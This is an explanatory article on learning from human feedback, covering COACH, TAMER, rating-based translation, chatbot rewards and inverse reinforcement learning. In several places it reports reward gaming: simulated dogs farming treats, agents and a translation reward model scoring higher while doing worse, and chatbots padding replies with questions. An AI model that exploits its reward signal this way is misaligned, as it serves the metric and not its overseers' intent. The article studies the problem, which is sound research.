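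Each participant then watched three runs and rated every step on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels that included a mild electric shock, scolding, praise and treats. The researchers had scripted the dog's moves. In the first two runs, it behaved as participants had been led to expect. In the third, every dog took the alright route, which began with a step to the left. The ratings for that step were as follows:

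| Dog's behaviour in the first two runs | Mean | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

People tended to reward the step if the dog had been bad before, and to punish it otherwise. Ratings in the bad-dog group differed from those in each of the other two groups (p < 0.01, corrected for multiple comparisons). The evidence that people in the bad-dog group rewarded the step is weaker. Their mean rating of 9.8 is significantly above zero on a one-sided test (Z = 1.71, p < 0.05), but would not be on a two-sided test at the usual 0.05 threshold.

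The ratings also varied a lot within each group. At least half of the people who had seen a bad dog gave the step about 24 or more, but the mean was 9.8, so some of the others must have punished it. The paper doesn't report how many people took part.

### Why the ratings look like an advantage

Suppose a dog has three possible actions, with action values of 1, 2 and 3, and nearly always takes the same one. The advantage of each action is its value minus the value of what the dog usually does:

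| The dog usually takes | Worst action (1) | Middle action (2) | Best action (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the worst action | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| the middle action | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| the best action | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The middle action scores +1 for a dog that usually does worse and −1 for one that usually does better. A fixed reward, action value or label for that action would be the same for both dogs.

MacGlashan and colleagues point out that advantages also match three techniques that professional animal trainers learn. They reward a good action less as the animal adopts it, give bigger rewards for bigger improvements, and reward a half-right action at first but punish it once the animal can do better. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* extends the idea beyond human feedback. Any signal that measures an agent against its own current ability is closer to an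 advantage than to a fixed reward. An example would be a novelty bonus that shrinks as the agent gets used to its surroundings.

The dog experiment only partly fits the advantage, however. For a dog that had taken the alright route all along, the advantage of the first step was about zero, yet people gave it −18.3. A dog that had got worse should have had the lowest score but got −10.8, although the difference between these two groups was not statistically significant.

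People may have been punishing disobedience. The scripted dog ignored all feedback, so people with an "alright" dog may have already punished the same detour twice, and trainers may scold harder when scolding has no effect. Or people may have been labelling the step as wrong because it wasn't on the shortest route. The experiment is good evidence that feedback depends on the learner's earlier behaviour, but much weaker evidence that people's ratings measure the advantage.

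### Putting the trainer in place of the critic

MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm around the advantage and called it COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). In an actor-critic algorithm like the prosthetic arm's, the critic calculates an error, δ, after each step. If the critic's predictions are accurate, δ equals the advantage of the last action on average. A program that gets the advantage directly from a person doesn't need a critic, so COACH keeps only the actor and uses the trainer's rating, f, in place of δ:

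$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\,\pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}\,f$$

Here θ is the set of numbers that define the policy, α is the size of the correction, and ∇π is the direction of change in θ that makes the action more likely. The program takes more probable actions more often, so it also corrects them more often. Dividing by the action's probability compensates for this.

Suppose the robot in the garden keeps a preference score for "up" and another for "right", and is more likely to choose the action with the higher score. Both scores start at 0, so each action has a 50% chance. The robot goes up and the trainer presses "good" (+1). With α at 1, the score for "up" rises to 0.5, the score for "right" falls to −0.5, and the chance of going up becomes 73%. A second "good" after the robot goes up again raises it to 82%. If the trainer presses nothing, f is 0 and the policy stays the same,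 so a satisfied trainer can stop responding without undoing what the robot has learned.

COACH handles late feedback in two ways. It applies each rating to the action taken a fixed number of steps earlier (d), and it also gives some credit to the actions before that. For this it uses an eligibility trace, a running record of past actions that fades by a factor λ at every step:

$$e \leftarrow \lambda e + \frac{\nabla_\theta\,\pi(s_{t-d},a_{t-d})}{\pi(s_{t-d},a_{t-d})}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha f e$$

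On their robot, the researchers set d to six steps (about 0.2 seconds) and λ to 0.95. With these settings, an action's share of the credit halved about every 0.45 seconds, much more slowly than on the prosthetic arm.

The robot also had a second trace, with λ at 0.9999, which took almost four minutes to halve. The trainer chose between the two traces by pressing different buttons. Ratings of +1 and −1 used the short trace. A rating of +4 used the long one and reinforced everything the robot had done in the last few minutes.

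### What the trainer has to get right

MacGlashan and colleagues show that COACH settles on a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. The result assumes that the trainer's ratings have the right average:

$$\mathbb{E}[f] = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - v(s)$$

The term v(s) can be any number that is the same for every action in a given state. The ratings are advantages if it equals V and action values if it is 0. Learning depends on how much better the trainer rates one action than another in the same state. An encouraging trainer who adds half a point to every rating does no harm on average, as long as each rating affects only the action it follows.

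This is still difficult for a trainer pressing a "good" button. Her ratings have to reflect the long-term consequences of each action, in the right proportions. The value Q also depends on the learner's current policy, so she has to know how the learner will behave afterwards, which she can only estimate by watching it. The result also does not apply if she keeps making the same mistake, such as punishing the run-up a mountain car needs to climb the hill.

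A later theoretical paper, *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, examines COACH when the trainer gives rewards or labels instead. According to the paper, COACH can then settle on a poor policy because it ignores the discount factor, γ. Suppose turning left earns 4 now and 10 one step later, while turning right earns 10 now and nothing afterwards. Left is better only if γ is above 0.6, but COACH behaves as if γ were 1 and chooses left whatever its value. The paper's abstract extends this criticism to advantage feedback, although according to the paper's analysis, COACH should converge when it receives advantages.

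The paper proposes a variant called E-COACH, which gives less weight to feedback later in a run and uses a trace that never fades. It offers proofs that E-COACH converges for all three kinds of feedback, as long as the trainer is consistent. But the proof for labels assumes that the learner can collect a 1 for every correct move forever, whereas the garden run ends at the door. With labels of 1 for correct moves and 0 for others, and γ at 0.9, pacing up and down again earns more than finishing, so the best policy for E-COACH would be to keep pacing. This problem did not arise in the paper's simulations, which used a 10×10 grid and no human trainers.

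### Three kinds of simulated trainer

MacGlashan and colleagues also compared COACH with Q-learning and TAMER in a small simulated grid. The agent had to travel from one corner to another without taking the direct line between them, which ran through forbidden squares. The researchers tested each algorithm with three kinds of computed feedback, 99 times each:

| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
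|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward: +5 at the goal, −1 in forbidden squares, otherwise 0 | learned fastest | could fail to learn | poor, but reasonable with a longer trace |
| Mostly labels: +1 for each correct move, with the same +5 and −1 | failed because of positive reward cycles | slightly better than COACH | good |
| Advantage over the agent's current policy | still poor after 100 attempts in 14% of runs | never improved in 29% of runs | best |

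COACH did well with both labels and advantages, which is useful because nobody can know in advance which kind of feedback a trainer will give. It avoided the loops that trapped Q-learning because each rating affected only the last action. With a longer trace, each rating also affects earlier actions, which helps when feedback is late but makes COACH more like an algorithm that collects reward. This is harmless if the ratings are true advantages, because later ones average out to zero, but they don't average out if the trainer keeps praising correct moves.

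The comparison is somewhat unfair to TAMER because the version tested added up all the ratings an action had received, whereas the real TAMER adjusts its prediction towards each new rating. However, a version that makes this adjustment also had difficulty with advantage feedback in the later paper's simulations.

### Five behaviours on a robot

The researchers then trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, using a Nintendo Wii controller. It could drive forward or backward, turn either way, or stay still. They taught it five behaviours with COACH and tried to teach it the same five with TAMER:

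| Behaviour | What the robot had to do | COACH | TAMER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push–pull | approach a distant ball and back away from a near one | learned | learned |
| Hide | turn away from a distant ball and back away from a near one | learned | learned |
| Ball following | drive to the ball | learned | learned |
| Alternate | go back and forth between the ball and a cylinder | learned | failed |
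| Cylinder navigation | drive to the cylinder | learned | failed |

With COACH, each behaviour took less than two minutes, including the time to check that it worked.

The trainer built the last two behaviours out of simpler ones. For "alternate", the trainer first taught the robot to approach the ball and turn away once it was close, then to do the same with the cylinder. TAMER lost part of what it had learned about the ball while learning about the cylinder, and the robot drifted off course on its way back to the ball.

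The trainer taught cylinder navigation through lure training. After the robot had learned to follow the ball, the trainer used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, then gave a single +4 that reinforced the whole approach. TAMER could not learn this way because it credited each rating only to very recent actions.

MacGlashan and colleagues traced TAMER's forgetting to the way it handles small rewards. They taught the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, using many presses in quick succession that added up to a large reward. They then taught it to drive forward when it saw the cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded this with a single press, and the robot drove forward.

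In TAMER, new ratings override old ones, so a trainer who gives less praise because she is satisfied can make the program unlearn the behaviour she is praising. Suppose TAMER predicts a rating of 5 for staying still and 4 for driving forward. The program stays still and the trainer gives +1, which is 4 less than predicted. If TAMER corrects half of that error, its prediction for staying still falls to 3, below the prediction for driving forward. In COACH, any positive rating makes the action more likely.

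The robot study is a demonstration rather than a measured comparison, since the trainer was one of the paper's authors and the paper gives no success rates or repeated trials. The trainer reduced praise as the robot improved, which suits COACH but causes problems for TAMER. Someone used to TAMER could have avoided some of the forgetting by continuing to give full-sized rewards. The robot used a variant of the update that changes the action preferences directly, so the convergence result doesn't strictly apply.

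### Deep COACH

The TurtleBot's program worked from image features that the researchers had designed by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* introduced Deep COACH, which uses a neural network to learn from raw images. Like Deep TAMER, it first trains an autoencoder without human feedback and later stores and reuses the feedback it receives. Deep COACH's autoencoder was trained on 10,000 images from the video game Minecraft. Each stored item of feedback is a window of up to ten steps that ends with a press of "good" or "bad".

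Deep COACH also fixes a problem with the original algorithm, which in the tests sometimes settled on one action so firmly that no amount of feedback could change it. This happens partly because the update is small when an action is already very likely. If the garden robot has a 99% chance of going up and the trainer presses "bad", the chance falls only to 98.98% with α at 1. Deep COACH adds a bonus for keeping the probabilities close to even, so a few presses are enough to make a different action the most likely.

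The agent then always takes the action with the highest probability instead of choosing at random in proportion to the probabilities. This makes its behaviour steady enough for a person to judge, but it departs from the theory behind the update, which requires random choices.

The researchers tested Deep COACH on two tasks in a square room in Minecraft. In the first, the agent had to find a gold block in the middle of the room. Deep COACH and Deep TAMER both learned to reach it consistently after a few attempts, while the original COACH did not. In the second, the agent had to keep walking clockwise around the edge of the room. Deep COACH learned this, though it occasionally cut across the middle. Deep TAMER stopped often, and in some trials it lost what it had learned and never recovered. The original COACH showed no regular pattern.

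Deep COACH needed 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than 100 presses per task. But two of the paper's authors did all the training, with three to five trials per task and settings they had tuned informally. Most of their feedback early in the block task was negative, whereas Sophie's trainers mostly gave praise from the start.

The trainers gave less feedback as the agent improved, and the paper presents this as a sign that their feedback depended on its policy. This isn't strong evidence, because the trainers had built an algorithm around that idea and knew they could stop praising good behaviour. Their feedback to Deep TAMER also declined.

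### Praise that doesn't stop

Ho and colleagues provided a more independent test in 2019, when they followed up their experiments with a cartoon dog, a path and a garden, although two of the researchers had also worked on COACH. In one experiment, 41 people trained a scripted dog that improved for four days and then followed the correct route perfectly for seven. By the end of those seven days, the advantage of a correct step was zero. People rewarded correct steps less as the days went by, but on the day after those seven they still gave them an average of 0.43 on a scale from −1 to 1.

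While the dog was learning, participants estimated its ability accurately, with an average correlation of 0.93 between their estimates and its true ability. They were less accurate at judging how much it had improved since the day before (0.49). People therefore seem to know the learner's current policy well enough to give something like an advantage, but they keep praising correct steps. Their feedback seems to mark steps as correct or incorrect, and to get weaker as the learner improves.

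People also kept up this praise when a learner exploited it. Ho and colleagues had 180 people train dogs that responded to their feedback. Some dogs treated the feedback as labels, much as SABL does, and the others tried to collect as much reward as possible. People taught both kinds to stay on the path, but only the dogs that treated feedback as labels reliably learned to go into the house. The reward-collecting dogs kept walking along the path for treats.

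Participants did not appear to give dogs that did this smaller rewards for correct steps than they gave the others. They even gave slightly more to the dogs that were best at planning how to collect rewards. The results were similar when the dogs never acted at random, and when participants taught a virtual four-year-old using only praise and scolding. The task was possible, since a simulated trainer that rewarded only entering the house and punished wrong turns succeeded with every type of learner.

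If people had given true advantages, they would have stopped praising a step once the dog took it every time, and the dog would have had no more treats to collect. COACH with a short trace might still learn from trainers who keep praising, since it did well with simulated labels, but Ho and colleagues did not test it. With a long trace, it would credit each treat to the moves before it, including the step back that let the dog earn the treat again.

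## Translation ratings: human scores as reward for text

When people rate a finished translation, it is clear which output the rating refers to. The system also receives each rating only once, so it can't accumulate reward by repeating the same behavior. But the system chooses a word at every position, and a single score for the whole sentence doesn't show which choice was wrong.

### One score and no alternatives

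Suppose a system translates the German headline "Heftiges Gewitter über der Hauptstadt" (heavy thunderstorm over the capital) as "Heavy weather over the capital", and a reader gives it three stars out of five. From the rating, the system learns only that this translation earned three stars. It doesn't learn that "weather" should be "thunderstorm", which a human translation would have shown, or how many stars "Heavy storm over the capital" would have earned, because nobody rated that version.

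Researchers call this the bandit setting, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler who pulls one lever sees what it pays but not what the others would have paid.

A translation system may get only one try at each sentence, whereas the garden robot could return to the same square and try another move. A sentence of 20 words drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 also has about 10^94 possible versions. Researchers therefore train the system on human translations first and use ratings only to improve it. Ratings are attractive because a bilingual reader can rate a translation much faster than she can write one, and websites can collect ratings from their users for free.

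Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, treated the rating as a reward that arrives after the last word. They cite Cobot and the prosthetic arm as earlier examples of learning from human feedback. Their policy chooses each word on the basis of the original sentence and the words it has already produced, and a critic predicts the rating from the same information. The update is:

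$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \sum_{t} \left[R - V(y_{<t})\right]\, \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here R is the rating, V is the critic's prediction before word t, and P is the probability the policy gave that word, given the original sentence x. Suppose the critic predicted 0.5 throughout and the headline is rated 0.6. Training then makes all five words more likely in this context, including "weather". It corrects this mistake only over many sentences, and only if translations that use "weather" for "Gewitter" tend to score lower than the critic predicts.

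COACH uses almost the same update, with the trainer's rating in place of the whole term in square brackets.

### Coarse, inconsistent and harsh raters

Nguyen and colleagues simulated human ratings. They started with BLEU, an automatic score based on how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one, treated it as the true rating, and distorted it in three ways.

To imitate a coarse scale, they rounded each score to a fixed number of levels. With two levels, like thumbs-up and thumbs-down, a score of 0.38 becomes 0.

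To imitate inconsistent raters, the researchers added random errors to the scores. They based the size of these errors on 7,200 translated sentences, each scored from 0 to 100 by several workers on Mechanical Turk. The workers mostly agreed about very good and very bad translations and disagreed about those in between. A translation with an average score of 50 could easily get individual scores anywhere from 20 to 80.

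To imitate harsh and lenient raters, they raised each score to a power, ρ. A lenient rater (ρ = 0.5) turns a score of 0.3 into 0.55, while an extremely harsh one (ρ = 4) turns it into 0.008.

The systems translated TED talks from German and Chinese into English. Each learned from nearly 200,000 human translations and then received one simulated rating for each of about 165,000 sentences. With undistorted ratings, the average BLEU score on these sentences rose by 2.82 points out of 100 for German and 1.08 for Chinese. The distortions reduced the gains as follows:

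| Distortion | Little or no effect | Clear effect |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse scale | six levels or more | smaller gains below six levels, but still at least one point with two |
| Inconsistent rater | errors with about 20% of the variance in the human data | about 30% of the gain lost when the variance matched the human data |
| Harsh or lenient rater | most settings kept at least 90% of the gain | up to 35% of the gain lost at ρ = 4 |

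Inconsistency did the most harm. Harshness and leniency probably mattered less because they don't change which of two translations scores higher, and because the critic learns what level of rating to expect. However, each simulated rater's harshness never changed. A real website has both harsh and lenient users, and if the system doesn't identify who gave each rating, the differences between users look like inconsistency.

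More than 95% of the rated sentences had also appeared in the first stage of training, so these gains mostly reflect better translations of familiar sentences. On new talks, training with undistorted ratings raised BLEU by 1.82 points for German and 0.86 for Chinese. Another round of training on human translations raised it by 1.48 and 1.18, so undistorted ratings were about as useful as human translations.

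These results are encouraging about noisy ratings, but the experiments did not test whether ratings measure the right thing. Nguyen and colleagues simulated every rater by distorting the same score they used to judge success, but real readers might consistently favour fluent translations that get the meaning wrong.

### Star ratings on eBay

The following year, *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) used real ratings from the online marketplace eBay. Shoppers who moved the mouse over a translated product title saw the original and could rate the translation from one to five stars. The data covered 69,412 titles translated from English into Spanish, with about 148,000 ratings. Half of the titles had an average rating of five stars.

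To check the ratings, the researchers asked three bilingual experts to rate 1,000 of the titles. The experts' average ratings did not correlate with the shoppers' (−0.05). For example, shoppers gave one translated title for a packet of bean seeds an average of 1 star, and the experts gave it 4.66.

The experts did not agree well with each other either. Their agreement was 0.12 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, although this measure treats a disagreement between four and five stars as being as serious as one between one and five. So part of the mismatch may come from the experts. Product titles are hard to judge because they are strings of keywords.

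Three other experts reviewed 2,000 of the shoppers' ratings and marked whether they agreed with each one. They agreed with 42.3%, mostly the high ratings. The shoppers had no instructions about what the stars meant, and some may have been rating the product, the picture or their purchase instead of the translation.

Kreutzer and colleagues then trained a translation system on these ratings. It learned offline, from a log of old translations and their ratings, because a company can't risk showing customers the output of a half-trained system. This made the bandit setting harder, because eBay's older system had always shown the translation it ranked as most likely. The log therefore contained only one translation of each title, and the new system could not try others.

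The simplest method raises the probability of each logged translation in proportion to its rating. This would make even poor translations more likely, as long as their rating is above zero. The researchers therefore subtracted the average of the earlier ratings from each new one. If that average is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, a translation rated 0.5 counts as −0.3 and becomes less likely.

A second method added a reward model, a function fitted to human judgements that predicts the reward for outputs nobody has judged. The method then trains a separate policy, using these predictions as rewards. TAMER also predicts ratings, but it uses them directly, by taking the action with the highest prediction.

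The table compares these methods with training the system to reproduce logged translations:

| Training | BLEU on new titles |
|---|---|
| None (the starting system) | 28.38 |
| Ratings as reward | 28.19 |
| The same ratings, shuffled at random | 28.19 |
| Ratings plus a reward model | 28.41 |
| Reproducing all the logged translations | 34.47 |
| Reproducing only those with five stars | 34.35 |
| Reproducing a random selection of the same size | 34.16 |

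Training with real ratings worked no better than training with shuffled ones. Training the system to reproduce logged translations brought a large gain, but it made no significant difference whether it used the five-star translations, a random selection or all of them. The starting system had not been trained on product titles, so any reasonable examples helped.

The training methods themselves could work. When Kreutzer and colleagues replaced the stars with simulated ratings based on BLEU, the first method reached 30.19 and the one with a reward model reached 31.11, while shuffled ratings again brought no improvement. The comparison is imperfect because the simulated ratings applied to the starting system's own translations and the real ones to another system's. Still, the quality of the ratings is the most likely reason for the failure.

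The reward model also failed when it learned from real ratings. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.12 with real ratings it had not seen, compared with 0.88 when it learned from simulated ones. Training against it raised the predicted rating by 1.49 points from 53.93, but left BLEU about the same and increased the number of corrections the translations needed. Kreutzer and colleagues found that the model greatly overrated translations with major faults. Knox and Stone's mountain car agents had similarly collected more predicted reward as they drove worse.

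These results don't rule out learning from ratings of translations. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a reward model fitted to a few hundred five-point ratings significantly improved a translation system. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence point to this result in their overview, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020).

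### What shoppers typed and clicked

The eBay study also used feedback that shoppers gave without being asked. When someone searched in Spanish, eBay translated the query into English, found matching products and translated their titles into Spanish. If the shopper clicked on a title, the researchers assumed that the product was what she wanted and that a good translation would use the words from her search.

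One shopper searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock) and clicked on a title that translated "lock" as "cerradura", another Spanish word for it. The new training method gave a reward of 1 for each word that matched or nearly matched a word in the query, and 0 for the others, so it favoured "candado". The researchers combined this with training on the logged translations, because otherwise the system would have learned only to repeat the query.

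Kreutzer and colleagues had 164,065 pairs of queries and titles. The share of query words that appeared in the translated titles rose from 63.2% with copying alone to 68.1% with the word rewards. BLEU rose only from 34.39 to 34.52, though the difference was statistically significant. Nearly all of the gain they emphasise, six BLEU points over the starting system, came from copying.

The study therefore modestly supports the idea that behaviour is a better signal than ratings. But it used different training methods for the two signals, so the comparison isn't exact. The queries also had an obvious advantage because they showed which words the shopper preferred, which makes them more like part of a demonstration than a rating.

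### Ratings of conversations

Conversation systems had already faced similar problems. Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016), in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, worked on a telephone service that recommended restaurants in Cambridge. After a call, the system could ask whether the conversation had been a success. A success earned 20 points, and each turn subtracted 1.

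The answers were sometimes wrong. In one example, a paid caller had to get a restaurant's phone number and address, received only the number, and still rated the call a success. Real customers often hung up without answering. Su and colleagues therefore trained a reward model on the answers while the system was learning, and designed it to allow for errors in them. The model estimated the probability that a call had succeeded. The system asked the caller only if the model was uncertain, and otherwise used the model's prediction as the reward. They report that the system needed much less feedback as a result.

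People can also explain what was wrong. In *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2016), Mechanical Turk workers wrote comments on 10,000 answers a program had given to questions about films. Learning to predict these comments raised the program's accuracy from 33.3% to 35.8%, and adding imitation of a small set of known correct answers raised it to 43.1%. Adding rewards for all the correct answers raised it by only one more percentage point. These rewards came from an answer key, so the study didn't test human ratings.

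Open-ended chat has no set of correct replies to score against. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues put more than 40 chatbots online for *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019) and collected 14,232 pairs of user messages and replies. Users could vote each reply up or down. The researchers also calculated rewards from features of the conversations, such as how positive the user's messages were, how often the user typed "ha", and whether the bot asked questions.

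They then trained new bots offline, which again raised the problem of outputs that nobody had judged. A bot that simply maximised a mixture of the calculated rewards asked a question in every turn, made each reply as long as possible and produced phrases such as "where did you say to me?" To prevent this, the researchers penalised the bots for moving away from the original language model. For each word, the bot receives:

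$$\frac{r}{c} + \log p(a \mid s) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Here r is the reward, c sets how much it counts, p is the original model's probability for the word, and π is the new bot's. If the original model gives a word a 10% chance and the new bot gives it 40%, the penalty is log 4, or about 1.39. The bot can still depart from the original model, but only where the reward outweighs the penalty.

To compare different signals, Jaques and colleagues trained a separate bot on each one. People on Mechanical Turk chatted with the bots and rated them on five seven-point scales, for a maximum total of 35. A second study, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, repeated the comparison with about three times as many conversation pairs:

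| What the bot learned to increase | Average total, 2019 | Average total, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Upvotes relative to downvotes | 13.00 | 14.53 |
| Positive feeling in the user's messages | 15.40 | 14.40 |
| Laughter from the user | 12.98 | 14.28 |
| Questions from the bot | 14.71 | 14.05 |
| Nothing (the original bot) | not given | 16.03 |

Both papers conclude that votes are too rare to train on well. The researchers had told users to vote, but most voted too rarely, much like the users of LambdaMOO. The scarcity is plausible, but the results only weakly support the claim that calculated signals work better. In the first study, the bot trained on votes did worse than the one trained on positive feeling. In the second, the two did about equally well, and the margins of error overlap in both studies.

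The votes were still useful for choosing among the calculated signals. In the second study, the researchers checked which signals were higher for upvoted replies and found that long conversations were not a sign of a good reply.

None of the trained bots in the second study scored as high as the original bot. The biggest gap was in the variety of their replies. Jaques and colleagues suspect that the bots had too few conversations to learn from and kept repeating the kinds of reply that had earned high rewards.

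## Inverse reinforcement learning: reward inferred from demonstrations

A learner gets very little information from a vote on a chatbot's reply. A demonstration of the task shows it what to do at every step, so some researchers tried to infer from demonstrations what reward people were maximising.

Abbeel and Ng (2004) point out in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that motorway traffic is different on every trip, so a car can't just copy the path its driver took last time, even though copying is the simplest way to use a demonstration. If the car has learned that the driver avoids collisions and prefers the right-hand lane, it can also handle traffic the driver never met.

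Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning finds behaviour that maximises a given reward function. Stuart Russell raised the problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng formalised it in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. In the basic version, the learner is given the states, the actions, where each action leads, the discount factor γ and the policy of an agent that acts optimally. It has to find the reward function that the agent is maximising.

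### One behaviour, many rewards

Suppose a cat chooses every minute whether to be in the kitchen or the study next, and it always chooses the kitchen. What reward does it get from each room?

Ng and Russell worked out which answers are possible. In the notation of The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), the agent's usual action a₁ is optimal if, for every other action a,

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0$$

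R lists the reward for each state, and each P lists where an action leads. The part after the first bracket gives the value of every state if the agent keeps following its policy. The first bracket compares where the two actions lead, and the agent's chosen action must never be worse than the alternative.

If the kitchen gives a reward of k per minute and the study gives s, being in the kitchen is worth k/(1−γ). Being in the study is worth s + γk/(1−γ), because the cat leaves for the kitchen after a minute. The difference is k − s, so the cat's behaviour is optimal whenever k is at least as large as s:

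| Kitchen | Study | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | always choose the kitchen |
| 100 | 99 | always choose the kitchen |
| −1 | −50 | always choose the kitchen |
| 0 | 0 | anything, including always choosing the kitchen |

The choice between these functions matters when the situation changes. If someone opens the door to a hall where the reward is 0, a cat with the rewards in the top row stays in the kitchen, but a cat with rewards of −1 and −50 moves to the hall. A cat with zero reward everywhere has no reason to prefer any room.

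Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. They chose the reward function that made the agent's action beat the next best one by the widest margin, within a limit on the size of the rewards. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, this rule gives the kitchen 1 and the study −1. They also subtracted a penalty for large rewards, to favour functions that reward only a few states. These rules produce a usable answer, but nothing in the cat's behaviour supports it over the others. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) instead calculated a probability distribution over reward functions to represent the uncertainty.

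### Matching the expert's counts

Abbeel and Ng avoided the ambiguity by requiring only that the learner perform as well as the expert, which it can do without knowing the expert's exact reward function.

They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as whether the car has hit another one or which lane it is in:

$$R(s) = w_1\phi_1(s) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s)$$

The designer chooses the features φ, and the weights w are unknown. A policy's total reward then depends only on how often each feature occurs, with later occurrences counting for less. Abbeel and Ng call these discounted counts feature expectations. If the learner's feature expectations match the expert's, both earn the same total reward, whatever the weights are.

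In the garden, the features could be "in the flower bed" and "at the door". With a discount factor γ of 0.9, driving around the flowers gives counts of 0 and 0.729, and driving across them gives 1 and 0.9. A robot that matches the detour's counts will do as well as the demonstrator, whether she minds the flowers a little or a lot.

The algorithm starts with any policy and repeats the following steps:

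1. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
2. If that margin is small enough, stop.
3. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, and add it to the list.

If the robot starts by driving across the flowers, the search goes like this:

| Round | Weight for flowers | Weight for door | Resulting policy | Flower count | Door count |
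|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | drives across the flowers | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | −0.99 | −0.17 | stays on the path and never enters the door | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.67 | 0.74 | takes the detour | 0 | 0.729 |

The demonstrator reaches the door later than the first robot, so her discounted count for the door is lower, and the algorithm initially gives the door a negative weight. The resulting policy falls short of hers in a different way, which corrects the weight. In the final weights, the penalty for the flowers is almost as large as the reward for the door. In the original reward function it was half the door's reward, but the robot takes the same route under both.

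Abbeel and Ng prove that the algorithm stops after a limited number of rounds. At least one of its policies then performs almost as well as the expert, judged by her own unknown reward function. The allowed loss, ε, can be as small as the designer likes, but a smaller loss requires more demonstrations. To keep within ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

$$m \geq \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

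The number of demonstrations, m, is about 1,750 for two features, a discount factor γ of 0.9, an allowed loss of a tenth of the highest possible reward, and 95% confidence. This is a worst-case figure, and the experiments needed far fewer.

The guarantee depends on the feature list. Suppose the only feature is the car's position across the road. A car that drives along the left verge on half its trips and the right verge on the rest has the same average position as a driver who always keeps to the middle. The algorithm could produce this behavior because it may have to match the driver's counts by choosing at random between policies before each trip. Abbeel and Ng also suggest that the designer could inspect the policies and pick one instead. If the features miss only a little of what the expert cares about, the loss is correspondingly small.

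They tested the method in a driving simulator. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm ran for 30 rounds, after which they picked a policy by inspection. Three of the styles show how the inferred weights turned out:

| Style | Time in collision, demonstrator | Time in collision, learner | Weight for collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid other cars | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
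| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | 0.234 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.009 |

The learner imitated all five styles recognisably. There was no true reward function to score it against, so this is a judgement by eye, supported by the similar counts. The weights mostly make sense too. An exception is the middle-lane driver's tiny positive weight for collisions, although the instructions for that style were to ignore other cars.

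### Demonstrators who make mistakes

People don't always choose the best action, so maximum-entropy methods assume that better behaviour is more likely but not certain. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the probability of a path proportional to e raised to the power of its total reward (when each action has only one possible outcome). A path that earns 1 more than another is then about 2.7 times as likely, and one that earns 3 more about 20 times. The learner looks for the weights that make the demonstrated paths most probable, and an occasional bad choice shifts them only slightly. At the best fit, the learner's feature counts again match the demonstrator's, but the method gives a single policy instead of an arbitrary mixture. It also rules out a reward of zero everywhere as an explanation for the cat's behaviour, because the cat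 would then choose each room half the time. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out more generally that a constant reward can explain any optimal behaviour, but not under a maximum-entropy model. Rewards of 1 and 0 would still be indistinguishable from 100 and 99, because only the difference affects the cat's choices.

Ziebart and colleagues tried this on over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The model predicted a route from the start and end of a new trip, and on average 78.8% of its distance matched the route the driver took. Assuming that drivers take the fastest route gave 72.4%, and the best rival method gave 77.7%, so most of the improvement came from learning the drivers' preferences rather than from the choice of learning method.

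Inverse reinforcement learning works only if people make mistakes in the way it assumes. To the learner, a driver who never uses a shortcut because she doesn't know about it looks the same as one who dislikes it, however many trips it observes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability And Misspecification In Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the real relationship between preferences and behaviour is too complex for any simple model to capture fully.

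### Learning aerobatics from flawed flights

The best-known early use of apprenticeship learning is a Stanford project that taught radio-controlled helicopters to perform aerobatics from an expert pilot's demonstrations. The pilot was Garett Oku, according to Live Science's *Robot Helicopter Teaches Itself How to Fly*.

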